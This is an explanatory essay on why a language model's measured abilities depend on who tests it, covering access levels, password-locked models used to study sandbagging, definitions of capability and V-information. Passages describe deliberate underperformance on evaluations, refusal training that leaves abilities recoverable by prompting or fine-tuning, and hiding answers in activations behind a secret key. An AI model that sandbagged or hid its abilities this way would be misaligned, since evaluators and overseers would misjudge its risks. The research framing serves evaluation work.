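# Whether a model has a capability depends on who is trying to extract it

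## What does it mean that a model's abilities depend on who is testing it?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, responds to text with more text, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Companies, governments and academics test what these models can do, and the results influence product decisions, laws and newspaper stories. Those results depend on the tester as well as the model. One person may type a question and get a wrong answer, while another gets the right answer from the same system by rewording the question, asking it fifty times, or training the model a little further first.

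An extractor is anyone who tries to get a behaviour or a fact out of a model, such as a member of the public, a company's own safety team, an outside auditor, or a thief with a stolen copy. Elicitation is any procedure meant to get a model's best performance on a task. An elicitation gap is the difference between the scores that two extractors get from the same model on the same task.

### What a tester can work on

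A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them, and they determine how it responds to an input, called the prompt. A prompt can be a question, an instruction, a document to summarise, or all three. While the model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. These change with every word, while the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, so a researcher who can read the activations can sometimes find traces of an answer that the model doesn't output.

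The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Sampling then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the pick differs from the most probable token. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time. At higher temperatures, repeated runs differ.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines fine-tuning as adapting a model after its initial training by training it on additional data. This changes the model's weights. The data are often worked examples, each a prompt with a good answer. Reinforcement learning can do without worked examples. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Scaffolding is the software around the model, such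 as a calculator, a web browser, a file for notes, or code that sends a failed attempt back for another try. It doesn't change the weights. According to the report, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from training after the initial stage and from extra computation at the time of use, which a tester may or may not pay for.

### One model, four verdicts

Suppose a company takes a model that translates French well and fine-tunes it on examples that give the correct English only when the prompt contains a secret string of twenty random characters. The other examples give the answers of a much weaker model. The fine-tuned model then translates *pamplemousse* as "grape", unless the string comes before the request, in which case it answers "grapefruit".

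In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built real models this way, mostly for programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) lists password locking as one of two widely established ways to study sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation.

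Four people now give the translation model the same test of 200 French words. The scores are made up for illustration.

| Extractor | Means | Words right | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | A chat window | 60 | It cannot translate French |
| Skilled prompter | A chat window, solved examples, many rewordings | 70 | It translates badly, and better prompts hardly help |
| Auditor | Permission to fine-tune, fifty correct word pairs | 175 | It translates well after light training |
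| Holder of the string | A chat window and the string | 180 | It translates well |

The skilled prompter fails in this example mainly because the company's training covered ordinary requests in many wordings, so a new wording still gets the weak answer. Guessing the string is also hopeless, because twenty characters drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits allow about 10<sup>31</sup> combinations.

The auditor does not know the string either. Fine-tuning on fifty correct pairs shifts the weights towards correct translation in general. None of the fifty words is on the test, so the pairs cannot have supplied the 175 right answers. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a few good demonstrations are often enough to unlock real password-locked models. But the auditor has now scored slightly different weights from the original ones, and it is not always clear whether fine-tuning revealed an existing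 ability or created a new one.

The person who has the string needs only that piece of information, not skill or special permission. A capability is hidden from someone when some available input or procedure would bring it out but they don't know which one. Good translation is hidden from the casual user and the prompter, but it was never hidden from the company.

### How extractors differ

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares outside evaluators by what they may do to a model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. To compare extractors in general, it helps to use finer categories: access, information, computing power, number of attempts, skill, and the ability to recognise a good answer.

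Access is what the extractor may do to the model. With black-box access, an extractor sends prompts and reads outputs. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the activations and the weights. Grey-box access is in between and might include the probability of each token. People define these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count the chain of thought (the reasoning text that many models write before answering) as black-box access and fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts the chain of thought as grey-box access and puts custom fine-tuning in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, with training data and source code. So if an auditor "had grey-box access", it may be unclear whether the auditor could fine-tune the model, which for the translation model is the difference between 70 words and 175.

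The secret string is an extreme example of information an evaluator might have. A more ordinary example is the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's text. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who has read it can better judge whether a model that fails to answer a dangerous question lacks the ability or is following an instruction to hold back.

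Testers can use computing power to fine-tune a model or to let it work longer on each question. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger token budgets and let them resubmit answers. The paper treats its results as a conservative lower bound because it used a single simple scaffold, and a more elaborate search might do better.

Repeated attempts can make success likely even when a single attempt almost always fails. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. When *p* is 5 per cent, fifty attempts will include at least one success about 92 per cent of the time.

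A correct answer among many samples is of little use to someone who cannot recognize it. A participant in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion of an early OpenAI model, complained that critics were sharing failures as proof that the model was stupid. The participant said that with an unlucky prompt at temperature zero, GPT-3 would always return the same wrong answer, even where sampling at temperature one and ranking the candidates would find the right one almost every time. According to the participant, this had happened in some of the shared examples. How much sampling and checking helps depends on the task. Someone who wants a computer program can run each candidate to see whether it works. Someone who wants the English for *pamplemousse* would need a dictionary to check fifty candidates, and could look the word up there instead of using the model. Reinforcement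 learning also requires someone or something to score the answers.

A tester's skill covers wording prompts, choosing training examples and building scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study using a benchmark of practical questions for AI assistants, argues that published scores mix up what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do. If one team tests model A with its best scaffold and another tests model B with a different one, the comparison is partly between the scaffolds.

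Evaluators also need time to apply their skill. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to build a custom scaffold or rerun tests that went wrong.

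Someone trying to extract a capability who is short of one resource can sometimes use another instead. The auditor did not have the string, but used fifty word pairs and some computing power in its place.

### Why the claim needs an extractor

The four people with the French test would not disagree if they compared their methods and results. "The model can translate French" is incomplete, just as "the shop is nearby" is incomplete until someone says where they are starting from. A complete version is "an extractor with a chat window, the string and one attempt per word will get at least 170 of these 200 words right". Whether that is true doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model, and the casual user could check it by using the same string. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues similarly defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions",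 and the extractor is one of those conditions.

In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis made the general point that saying something can happen means that it is compatible with certain facts, and that context determines which facts. Unlike an ape, Lewis could speak Finnish, given the facts about his throat and nervous system. But he had never learned the language, and given that fact as well, he could not speak it. Both statements are true, and they conflict only if a speaker switches between sets of facts without noticing.

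Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, offers the Finnish case as a counterexample to this account of ability. If "compatible" means logically compatible, then never having learned Finnish does not rule out speaking it, because there is no contradiction in an untaught person uttering Finnish sentences. The objection to the definition is fair, but the argument about models depends only on the observation that "can" shifts with the facts a speaker has in view, which the objection doesn't refute. A tester can list the relevant facts (the access, the information and the number of attempts) and measure a score instead of working out what is logically possible.

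For some purposes, it is sensible to say that the holder of the string has found out what the model can *really* do and that the other three have fallen short. This makes the most favourable extractor the standard, which only works if we limit the extractor's data and computing power. With enough of both, an extractor could train almost any large model to do almost anything that models can learn, and "can really do" would no longer distinguish one model from another. For other purposes, a different standard is better. A traveller deciding whether to rely on the locked model in a restaurant in Lyon should go by the casual user's score.

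The extractor can also be a class of people, such as anyone who has fifty correct word pairs and permission to fine-tune the model. The claim is then that some procedure available to that class would succeed. This can be true before anyone has tried it, as it was for the French model before the auditor began.

### How people misread low scores

One success is usually enough to show that a model has an ability, provided that the prompt did not contain the answer and the result was not a fluke. A failure shows only that the procedures the tester tried did not work. It is still evidence that the model lacks the ability, and stronger evidence when the tester had more to work with. If the auditor had also scored 70, there would be much better reason to think that the model knew little French. Readers go wrong when they treat a weak tester's failure as proof that an ability is absent.

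When the ability is dangerous, that mistake can lead a company to release a model it should have held back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants that May, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It adds that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. It calls for evaluators to document the version of the system, the test environment, the elicitation procedure and what they counted as success.

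Academic papers often leave such details out. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education and other fields. They estimate that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Among full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2 per cent disclose whether it was on or off. *Frontier Lag* describes a composite case in which researchers give GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, a single plain prompt with no reasoning, tools or web search, then write in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract cannot know how little the researchers tried. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so their audit does not show how many of the failures would have remained if the testers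 had tried harder.

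## How should "the model can do X" be defined?

Researchers have not agreed on what it means to say that a model "can" do something, such as diagnose patients. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, researchers usually assume, without saying so, that a model has a capability if it does well on a benchmark, a set of test questions that seem to require that capability. Results then depend heavily on which questions the benchmark contains, and researchers settle conflicting claims informally.

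Several authors have proposed more careful definitions. Four cases based on the 200-word French test show where these definitions differ. The scores are again made up.

- The password-locked model translates 60 words correctly for an ordinary user and 180 when the secret string is in the prompt.
- A second model knows almost no French but reads English well. With a French–English dictionary in its prompt, it gets 190.
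- A company trains the second model on a billion words of French and gives it the test without the dictionary. It gets 185.
- A third model met the 200 test words and their answers during training. It gets all 200 right and fails on almost every other French word.

### Success under some conditions

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) define "the model" as the function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. They treat everything else as background conditions: the prompt, the software that splits text into tokens, the sampling method, and any filter on the output. A tester must also choose a set of queries and a rule for what counts as success on each. In a test of French translation, for example, the queries might be single French words, and success might be giving the right English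 word.

Harding and Sharadin suggest that most practitioners work with what they call the orthodox analysis, which says that a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across the queries. Success must be reliable so that lucky results don't count. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could produce a perfect translation once, but nobody would credit it with knowing French.

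Other definitions define reliability more precisely. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as a capability only if the model's probability of success with limited compute is above a chosen threshold. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for a stable pattern across groups of similar questions, because a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answer.

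*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires a model's average score, over a distribution of queries and a distribution of prompts, to stay above a baseline. The locked model's average stays near 60 words out of 200 because the right twenty characters almost never turn up in ordinary prompts. The orthodox analysis requires only one good prompt, so under it the locked model gets credit for 180.

Harding and Sharadin object that reliable success can still be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add. That instruction fails for any question with a different answer. But a prompting strategy, as they define it, can be any function from queries to prompts, and one such function writes the correct sum into the instruction every time, so the model gets every sum right by copying.

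They also give real examples. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of logical inference largely through shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on questions designed to make those shortcuts fail. Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions.

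### Success when the model "tries"

Harding and Sharadin base their definition on an old idea in philosophy, that "she can" means "she would if she tried". On their conditional analysis, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained as directed at the task. They call producing such output "trying" for convenience, without claiming that a model has a will.

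One proposed test of whether a model is trying to do a task is to change the input in two ways. The first is a change that matters to the task, which should change the output. For example, replacing 23 with 24 in "what is 23 + 34?" should change the answer. The second is a change that doesn't matter, such as rewording the question as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?", which should leave the answer the same. A model following an instruction to output 57 fails the first check. A model following an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, since its answer may change when only the wording does.

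In a full evaluation, the tester runs many queries under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for trying, and measures success among the rest. If a model tries on only three queries in a thousand and gets all three right, that is weak evidence of ability. Harding and Sharadin accept that the result is less reliable when the tester discards more outputs.

The model that memorised the 200 answers clearly fails the test. It gets answers wrong when the tester swaps in other French words, so recall explains its score better than translation does. Harding and Sharadin would still say it has a narrower ability in a setting where only those 200 words come up.

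The model with the dictionary is harder to test because, like a translator's, its answer changes with the French word and stays the same when the request is reworded. To detect the lookup, the tester has to think of altering the dictionary. If the tester changes the entry for *pamplemousse* to "teapot" and the model answers "teapot", it is looking words up. Harding and Sharadin admit that suitable changes can be hard to find, give translation as an example, and suggest that testers may sometimes need to look inside the model.

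The locked model shows another weakness in the analysis. Without the string, it translates *pamplemousse* as "grape". Its answer changes with the French word but not with the wording of the request. By the behavioural test, the model is therefore trying to translate and failing, although it was trained to imitate a weaker model. The full analysis still gives the right verdict, because one possible set of background conditions includes the string. But a tester who doesn't have the string would not reach that verdict by following the procedure.

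Separating trying from succeeding is more helpful with refusals. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human ratings to train a model to decline harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly makes the model less likely to try, while leaving the ability in place, which would explain why a clever prompt or a little fine-tuning can bring the behaviour back.

Harding and Sharadin also consider a model trained so effectively that no prompt could make it try to do X. Such a model seems to have lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. One repair is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. For a language model, they measure availability by the probability that it produces text that counts as the action. They define that probability relative to an input and a set of background conditions, so the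 repaired analysis still depends on what the tester does.

### Possessing an ability, and bringing it out with light training

In their work on password locking, Greenblatt and colleagues use a simpler, informal definition. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to inputs that represent the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. They also use French vocabulary as their example. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. Some people may still fail to elicit a capability that a model possesses, as the casual user failed to get good translations.

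This definition counts only what prompts can elicit, so in effect it assumes that whoever is trying to extract the capability can only prompt the model. Greenblatt and colleagues say that it covers what someone could misuse through a developer's interface, but leaves out abilities that people who hold the weights could easily elicit by fine-tuning.

An older definition includes fine-tuning. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, counts a model as capable of a task if someone can make it do the task by prompting, fine-tuning on much less data than the original training used, "model surgery", or a similar technique. The technique must draw on abilities latent in the model instead of adding new ones. Beth, one of the researchers, repeated the definition that year in a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website.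 She invited others to measure how far models fall short of what their users want.

The Codex researchers used the definition to argue that their model sometimes wrote worse code than it could. They placed three solved problems before each test problem in the prompt. When those solutions contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than when they were correct, and the gap was wider for larger models. Instructing the model to write correct code helped only a little.

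The researchers also considered the explanation that the buggy examples might be so unfamiliar that the model was incapable of writing good code *after seeing them*. They thought this unlikely because the training data contained plenty of poor code. But the explanation makes sense only if a model's capabilities can depend on what is already in the prompt.

A footnote in the paper mentions "various problems and subtleties, which this margin is too small to contain". Some of them came up in the comments under Beth's post. One commenter had no precise definition of fine-tuning light enough to reveal knowledge without adding any. Another objected to a further clause, under which a model is capable of X if it can do some task Y that requires X. For example, adding three-digit numbers seems to require adding single digits. The commenter argued that a tester who sees only outputs cannot know that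 the model does X as a separate step, since it might compute something larger from which the answer to X follows. Someone replied that a model might use X in making plans without being able to report it, as people use knowledge they cannot put into words. Showing this would require evidence from inside the model.

The post also gives a practical test for prompts, which is whether the prompt would help a human do the task better. A prompt that improves the model's performance without adding information about the task would not. For example, a dictionary would help a human translate French, but twenty random characters would not.

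The table shows whether each high score counts, under each definition, as showing that the original model can translate French.

| Definition | 180 with the string | 190 with a dictionary | 185 after retraining | 200 from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthodox analysis | Yes | Yes | No, retraining makes a new model | Yes, if the queries are the test words |
| Conditional analysis | Yes | No, the model is looking words up | No, retraining makes a new model | No, the model is recalling answers |
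| Possession | Yes, but hidden from most people | No, the prompt is not reasonable | No, only prompts count | No, the test words do not represent French |
| 2021 definition | Yes | No, if the dictionary adds the ability | No, the data add the ability | Unclear, it has no rule for choosing test words |

### Why an unlimited extractor makes every model capable of everything

The words "reasonable" and "latent" exclude cases like the dictionary. Without them, any model that reads well would count as a translator, given the right prompt. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes a similar case in arithmetic, where a model can add and a prompt teaches it to multiply by using additions. It is unclear whether the prompt revealed an ability or created one.

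The problem has a mathematical version. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that a single fixed Transformer (the type of network behind most large language models) can compute any function that a computer can, given the right prompt. The prompt encodes a program as a list of simple instructions, such as moving one cell to the left, writing a 1, or jumping to another instruction if the current cell holds a 0. The network carries out these instructions one at a time and uses its chain of thought to keep track.

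The network cannot have memorised every function, because there are infinitely many and its size is finite. The prompt cannot list the answers either, because it is finite and may have to work for infinitely many inputs. Instead, the prompt provides a method for the particular task, and the network can follow it.

Qiu and colleagues designed their network by hand and assumed exact arithmetic, but others have found similar results for models that companies had already trained, without changing the models' weights. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, developed a system prompt under which Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 correctly applied each of the 2,027 rules of a general-purpose computer. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) reports the same result for Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct with 1,857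 rules.

So in principle, some input would make the 2024 Gemini model work through the best chess program one rule at a time, and therefore play as well as that program. Under the orthodox analysis, the model would then have the ability to play superhuman chess. But the input would contain the chess program, and a single move might take longer than anyone could wait.

Access to the weights creates the same problem. Full retraining can teach a model almost anything, and unlimited model surgery may do as much without any training. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) started with an untrained ResNet-101, a large image-recognition network, whose weights were random. The researchers searched for a set of connections to keep, without changing any weight values, and the part they kept outperformed VGG-16, an established image model. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*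 (2020) gives a proof that removing connections from a large enough random network is as powerful as adjusting its weights. Under a definition that allows any surgery, an untrained network is therefore capable of recognising images.

### A definition that names the extractor

Some papers already define capability relative to stated conditions. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, defines a model's capability on task *X* as Cap(*X*; *a*), the probability of success when the tester puts the task's prerequisites in state *a*. If the task is to add up the heights of the bars on a chart, reading those heights might be a prerequisite. The model then has a separate capability value for each condition the tester sets: no heights supplied, correct heights supplied, or false heights supplied.

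*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, defines an AI system's capabilities in terms of resources. Contextual capabilities are what the system could do with the resources it has now, and reachable capabilities include what it could do with resources it could obtain. In the paper's example, GPT-4 may not be able to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can use an online calculator. Absolute capabilities are what the system could do with any hypothetical set of resources. This last definition has the problem of the unlimited extractor, because the hypothetical resources include the calculator.

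The definition below is a synthesis of these ideas, not one that any of these authors proposed. It has five parts.

1. The model *M* is the set of weights before the extractor starts work.
2. The task *T* is a supply of queries and a rule for scoring the answers. The extractor must settle on a procedure before seeing the queries that count.
3. The level *t* is the average score required. For 170 words out of 200, *t* is 0.85.
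4. The extractor class *E* is the set of procedures that a given kind of access permits. A procedure covers everything done to get from the model to its answers, including prompts, repeated sampling, tools and fine-tuning.
5. The budget *b* limits computing power, attempts, training examples, working hours, and the amount of text about the task that a procedure may supply.

A model *M* can do task *T* at level *t* for extractor class *E* with budget *b* if *E* contains a procedure that uses no more than *b* and gets *M* to an average score of at least *t* on *T*.

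The model that memorised 200 answers fails this test when the queries are new French words. The model with the dictionary passes if the budget allows a dictionary and fails otherwise. Both results are useful, because someone who can paste in a dictionary can get translations from the model.

A tester can find out how much the model contributes by running the same procedure on a comparison model that reads equally well but knows no French. If both models score 190, the dictionary accounts for the score. The same check works for the prompt that contains the correct sum, because any model that can copy will pass. Choosing a fair comparison model takes judgement, and the results are harder to interpret when the procedure includes fine-tuning.

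Limiting how much text can be supplied distinguishes the dictionary from the secret string. Suppose each French word has 5,000 equally likely English translations. Picking out the right one takes log<sub>2</sub> 5,000, or about 12.3 bits. The secret string has twenty characters, each drawn from 36 possibilities, so it carries about 103 bits. That is enough to specify the translations of about eight words, but adding the string raises the locked model's score by 120 words. Most of those answers must therefore come from the weights.

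If a model can do a task for one extractor class and budget, it can also do it for any larger class or budget, since the successful procedure is still available. A model that cannot do the task for a powerful class therefore cannot do it for any weaker class contained in it.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small differences between extractors can add up. If a test falls short in nine ways, and each leaves 95 per cent of the model's performance, 63 per cent remains. If each leaves 90 per cent, 39 per cent remains. They note that real shortfalls interact, so multiplying them gives only a rough estimate.

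### A working procedure may exist without being findable

The casual user and the person with the string both have a chat window, so they have access to the same procedures, including typing the right twenty characters before the French word. By the definition above, the locked model can translate French at a high level for anyone with a chat window, including the casual user who gets 60 words right.

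This calls for a separate claim about who can find a working procedure. A party can find one within budget *b* if its whole search, including failed attempts, uses no more than *b* and has a high chance of success, say 90 per cent. Whether it can do so depends on what it already knows, since the person with the string doesn't need to search for it and the casual user has no realistic chance of guessing it.

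The auditor's fine-tuning is also a search, and it ends with a different procedure that works.

Greenblatt and colleagues' term "hidden" covers both a prompt that a user could find in five minutes and one that nobody could guess. These call for different precautions, because a user may discover an easy prompt at any time, while a long secret string can't be guessed but is no longer hidden from anyone it leaks to.

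It is also easier to test whether people can find a working prompt than whether one exists. An evaluator can give ten teams a week each and count how many succeed, which measures what similar teams can find in that time. Even if every team fails, a prompt that nobody tried might still work.

### Is the ability in the model all along?

A realist about abilities would object that this confuses an ability with the evidence for it. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes Firestone, who describes competence in terms of "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity". For example, a child may understand that other people can have false beliefs but fail a test of this because the wording confuses her.

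Similarly, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a language model without chat training may be unable to answer such a test in the required format, yet show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different answers. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses the model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as three tokens and have no direct access to the letters, which makes the failure more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. On this view, the casual user and the person with the string were using the same weights and saw different performances of the same competence.

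The realist is right that the explanation lies partly in the model. One string improves the locked model's answers to 120 different words because of something in its weights, and a model that never learned French has nothing similar. Finding that mechanism would also help predict which other extractors would succeed. But to say whether the model "can" translate, someone would still have to specify what is supposed to trigger the mechanism.

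A model's capability is like sugar's solubility. A sugar cube is soluble even in a cupboard because of its structure. But sugar dissolves in water and not in cooking oil, so "soluble" is incomplete without a liquid. People can usually leave out the water because everyone assumes it. People who test language models share no such assumption, since one tester may have only a chat window while another can fine-tune the model.

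The random image network is a problem for a realist who says that a model has an ability if *any* trigger would bring it out. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* gives one definition under which a model has a capability if any circuit inside it can perform the task, even if the circuit is never active. The image network, an untrained ResNet-101, contained such a circuit, so by that definition it could already recognise images.

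A more cautious realist could count only triggers that remove an obstacle. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) gives the example of someone who knows English but cannot use it because of a brain lesion. It argues that a person can know how to do something without being able to do it only if removing some obstacle would be enough to produce the ability. The missing string looks like such an obstacle. But the article counts practice, along with medical treatment, as a way to remove obstacles, and most people could learn French with enough practice. The cautious realist therefore still has to say how much practice counts as removing an obstacle, which means setting a limit on the extractor's budget.

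## How can information be present in a model and still be unusable?

When the password-locked French model translates *pamplemousse* as "grape", a researcher may still be able to work out "grapefruit" from the model's activations. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of information gives a precise meaning to the claim that the activations contain the answer, but its measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. A newer measure, V-information, depends on what the reader can compute.

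### Why encryption removes no information

Entropy measures how unpredictable a quantity is. If *Y* takes the value *y* with probability *p*(*y*), its entropy in bits is

*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*y*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has only 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right. The conditional entropy *H*(*Y*|*X*) is how unpredictable *Y* remains, on average, to someone who knows *X*. The mutual information between *X* and *Y* is *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*).

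Suppose a spy intercepts a long message encrypted with RSA, a system in which anyone may know the encryption key but only the recipient has the decryption key. In the simplest form of RSA, each message has exactly one ciphertext, so with enough time the spy could encrypt every possible message until one matched. The ciphertext therefore leaves no uncertainty about the message. By Shannon's measure, the mutual information between the two is as high as if the spy had the message itself, although no real spy could try so many messages.

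A one-time pad removes the message's information from the ciphertext. It combines the message with a truly random key of the same length that is never reused, so the ciphertext fits every message of that length equally well. Most encryption relies instead on a short key and on limits to the opponent's computing power.

### Information for a particular reader

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) builds those limits into the measure. The observer can predict *Y* only with functions from a set V, called the predictive family. Each function *f* takes a value of *X*, or a blank input ∅, and returns a probability for every possible answer. Its loss on a question depends on the probability it gave the right answer, and is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for 1/2, and 3 bits for 1/8.

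The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average loss that functions in V can reach or get arbitrarily close to:

*H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*|*X*) = inf<sub>*f* in V</sub> E[−log<sub>2</sub> *f*[*X*](*Y*)]

The V-entropy, *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*), is the same quantity when the input is always blank. V-information is the difference between them:

*I*<sub>V</sub>(*X*→*Y*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*|*X*)

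It is the number of bits by which seeing *X* improves the best prediction this observer can make.

A set of functions V is a predictive family only if it has a property called optional ignorance. If a function in V returns the distribution *P* for any input, V must also contain a function that returns *P* for every input, including the blank one. The observer can therefore always ignore *X*, so V-information is never negative. It is zero if *X* and *Y* are independent.

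Most neural networks can learn to ignore an input, because training can set the weights on it to zero. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample, a network with a random first layer that training cannot change. That layer mixes the inputs, so the later layers may be unable to ignore one of them.

If V contains every function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise, it equals the variance of *Y* multiplied by *R*<sup>2</sup>, the share of that variance the regression explains. So the familiar *R*<sup>2</sup> already measures the information usable by an observer who can only fit straight lines.

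### A bit that linear predictors miss

Suppose a yes-or-no question has an answer *y*, which is equally likely to be 1 (yes) or 0 (no). While processing the question, a model stores two bits in its activations. The first, *r*, is random. The second, *s*, is *y* XOR *r*, which is 1 when *y* and *r* differ and 0 when they are the same. The four combinations of *y* and *r* are equally likely.

| Answer *y* | Stored bit *r* | Stored bit *s* |
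|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two stored bits together determine *y*, which is 1 exactly when they differ, so the pair has 1 bit of mutual information with *y*, even though neither bit gives any information about *y* by itself.

An observer limited to logistic regression, a common tool for reading activations, computes a score *z* = *ar* + *bs* + *c* and predicts that *y* is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). The scores are *c* and *a* + *b* + *c* in the two cases where *y* is 0, and *b* + *c* and *a* + *c* in the two cases where *y* is 1. Both pairs add up to *a* + *b* + 2*c*, so the average score is the same whether *y* is 0 or 1. A confident mistake also raises the loss more than an equally confident right answer lowers it. The loss is therefore lowest when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero, which gives a probability of 1/2 every time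 and a loss of 1 bit. The observer could do as well with a blank input, so the V-information is 0.

A second observer can also use the product *rs*. Since *y* = *r* + *s* − 2*rs*, the score *z* = 20(*r* + *s* − 2*rs*) − 10 is −10 when *y* is 0 and 10 when *y* is 1. The average loss is below 0.0001 bits, and larger multipliers bring it arbitrarily close to zero. This observer therefore gets 1 bit of V-information from the same activations.

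### When reading the bit takes a key

The observer without the product term could easily learn to use it, but cryptography gives a harder version of the example. The model now stores a number *n*, different for each question, in place of *r*, along with *s* = *y* XOR *F*<sub>*k*</sub>(*n*). The function *F*<sub>*k*</sub> uses a secret key *k* of 128 random bits to turn *n* into a single bit. It is pseudorandom, so without the key no efficient procedure can tell its outputs from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage.

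Someone with the key computes *F*<sub>*k*</sub>(*n*), combines it with *s*, and gains 1 bit about *y*, while an efficient observer without the key gains almost nothing. Suppose some efficient predictor could recover *y* from *n* and *s* noticeably better than chance. Anyone could then use it to test whether a bit *b* came from *F*<sub>*k*</sub>(*n*) or from a coin flip. They would pick *y* at random, give the predictor *n* and *y* XOR *b*, and check its answer. The predictor would be right half the time if *b* came from a coin flip, because *y* XOR *b* would then be independent of *y*, and more often if *b* came from *F*<sub>*k*</sub>(*n*). Many trials would reveal the difference, so *F* would not be pseudorandom.

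An observer with unlimited computing power could find the key from some solved examples. Each example reveals an output of *F*<sub>*k*</sub>, and about half of the wrong keys would have given the other output. After 200 examples, it is very unlikely that any wrong key still fits. The observer can try all 2<sup>128</sup> keys, keep the one that fits, and use it to read all the remaining answers. The same 200 examples don't help an efficient observer read those answers.

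V has to be chosen carefully here, because the key holder's predictor is itself efficient. If V contained every efficient function, it would include one with the key written into it, and the V-information would be 1 bit even for people who don't have the key. As the password-locked model also showed, a procedure can exist without someone being able to find it. One solution is to fix the predictor before choosing the key at random, then average over keys.

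Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, choose the secret at random in this way when they analyse pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string. If a generator stretches 128 bits into a million, the Shannon entropy of its output is at most 128 bits. But they prove that the entropy is nearly the full length of the string for an observer limited to polynomial time (running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length).

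### Computation can make information usable

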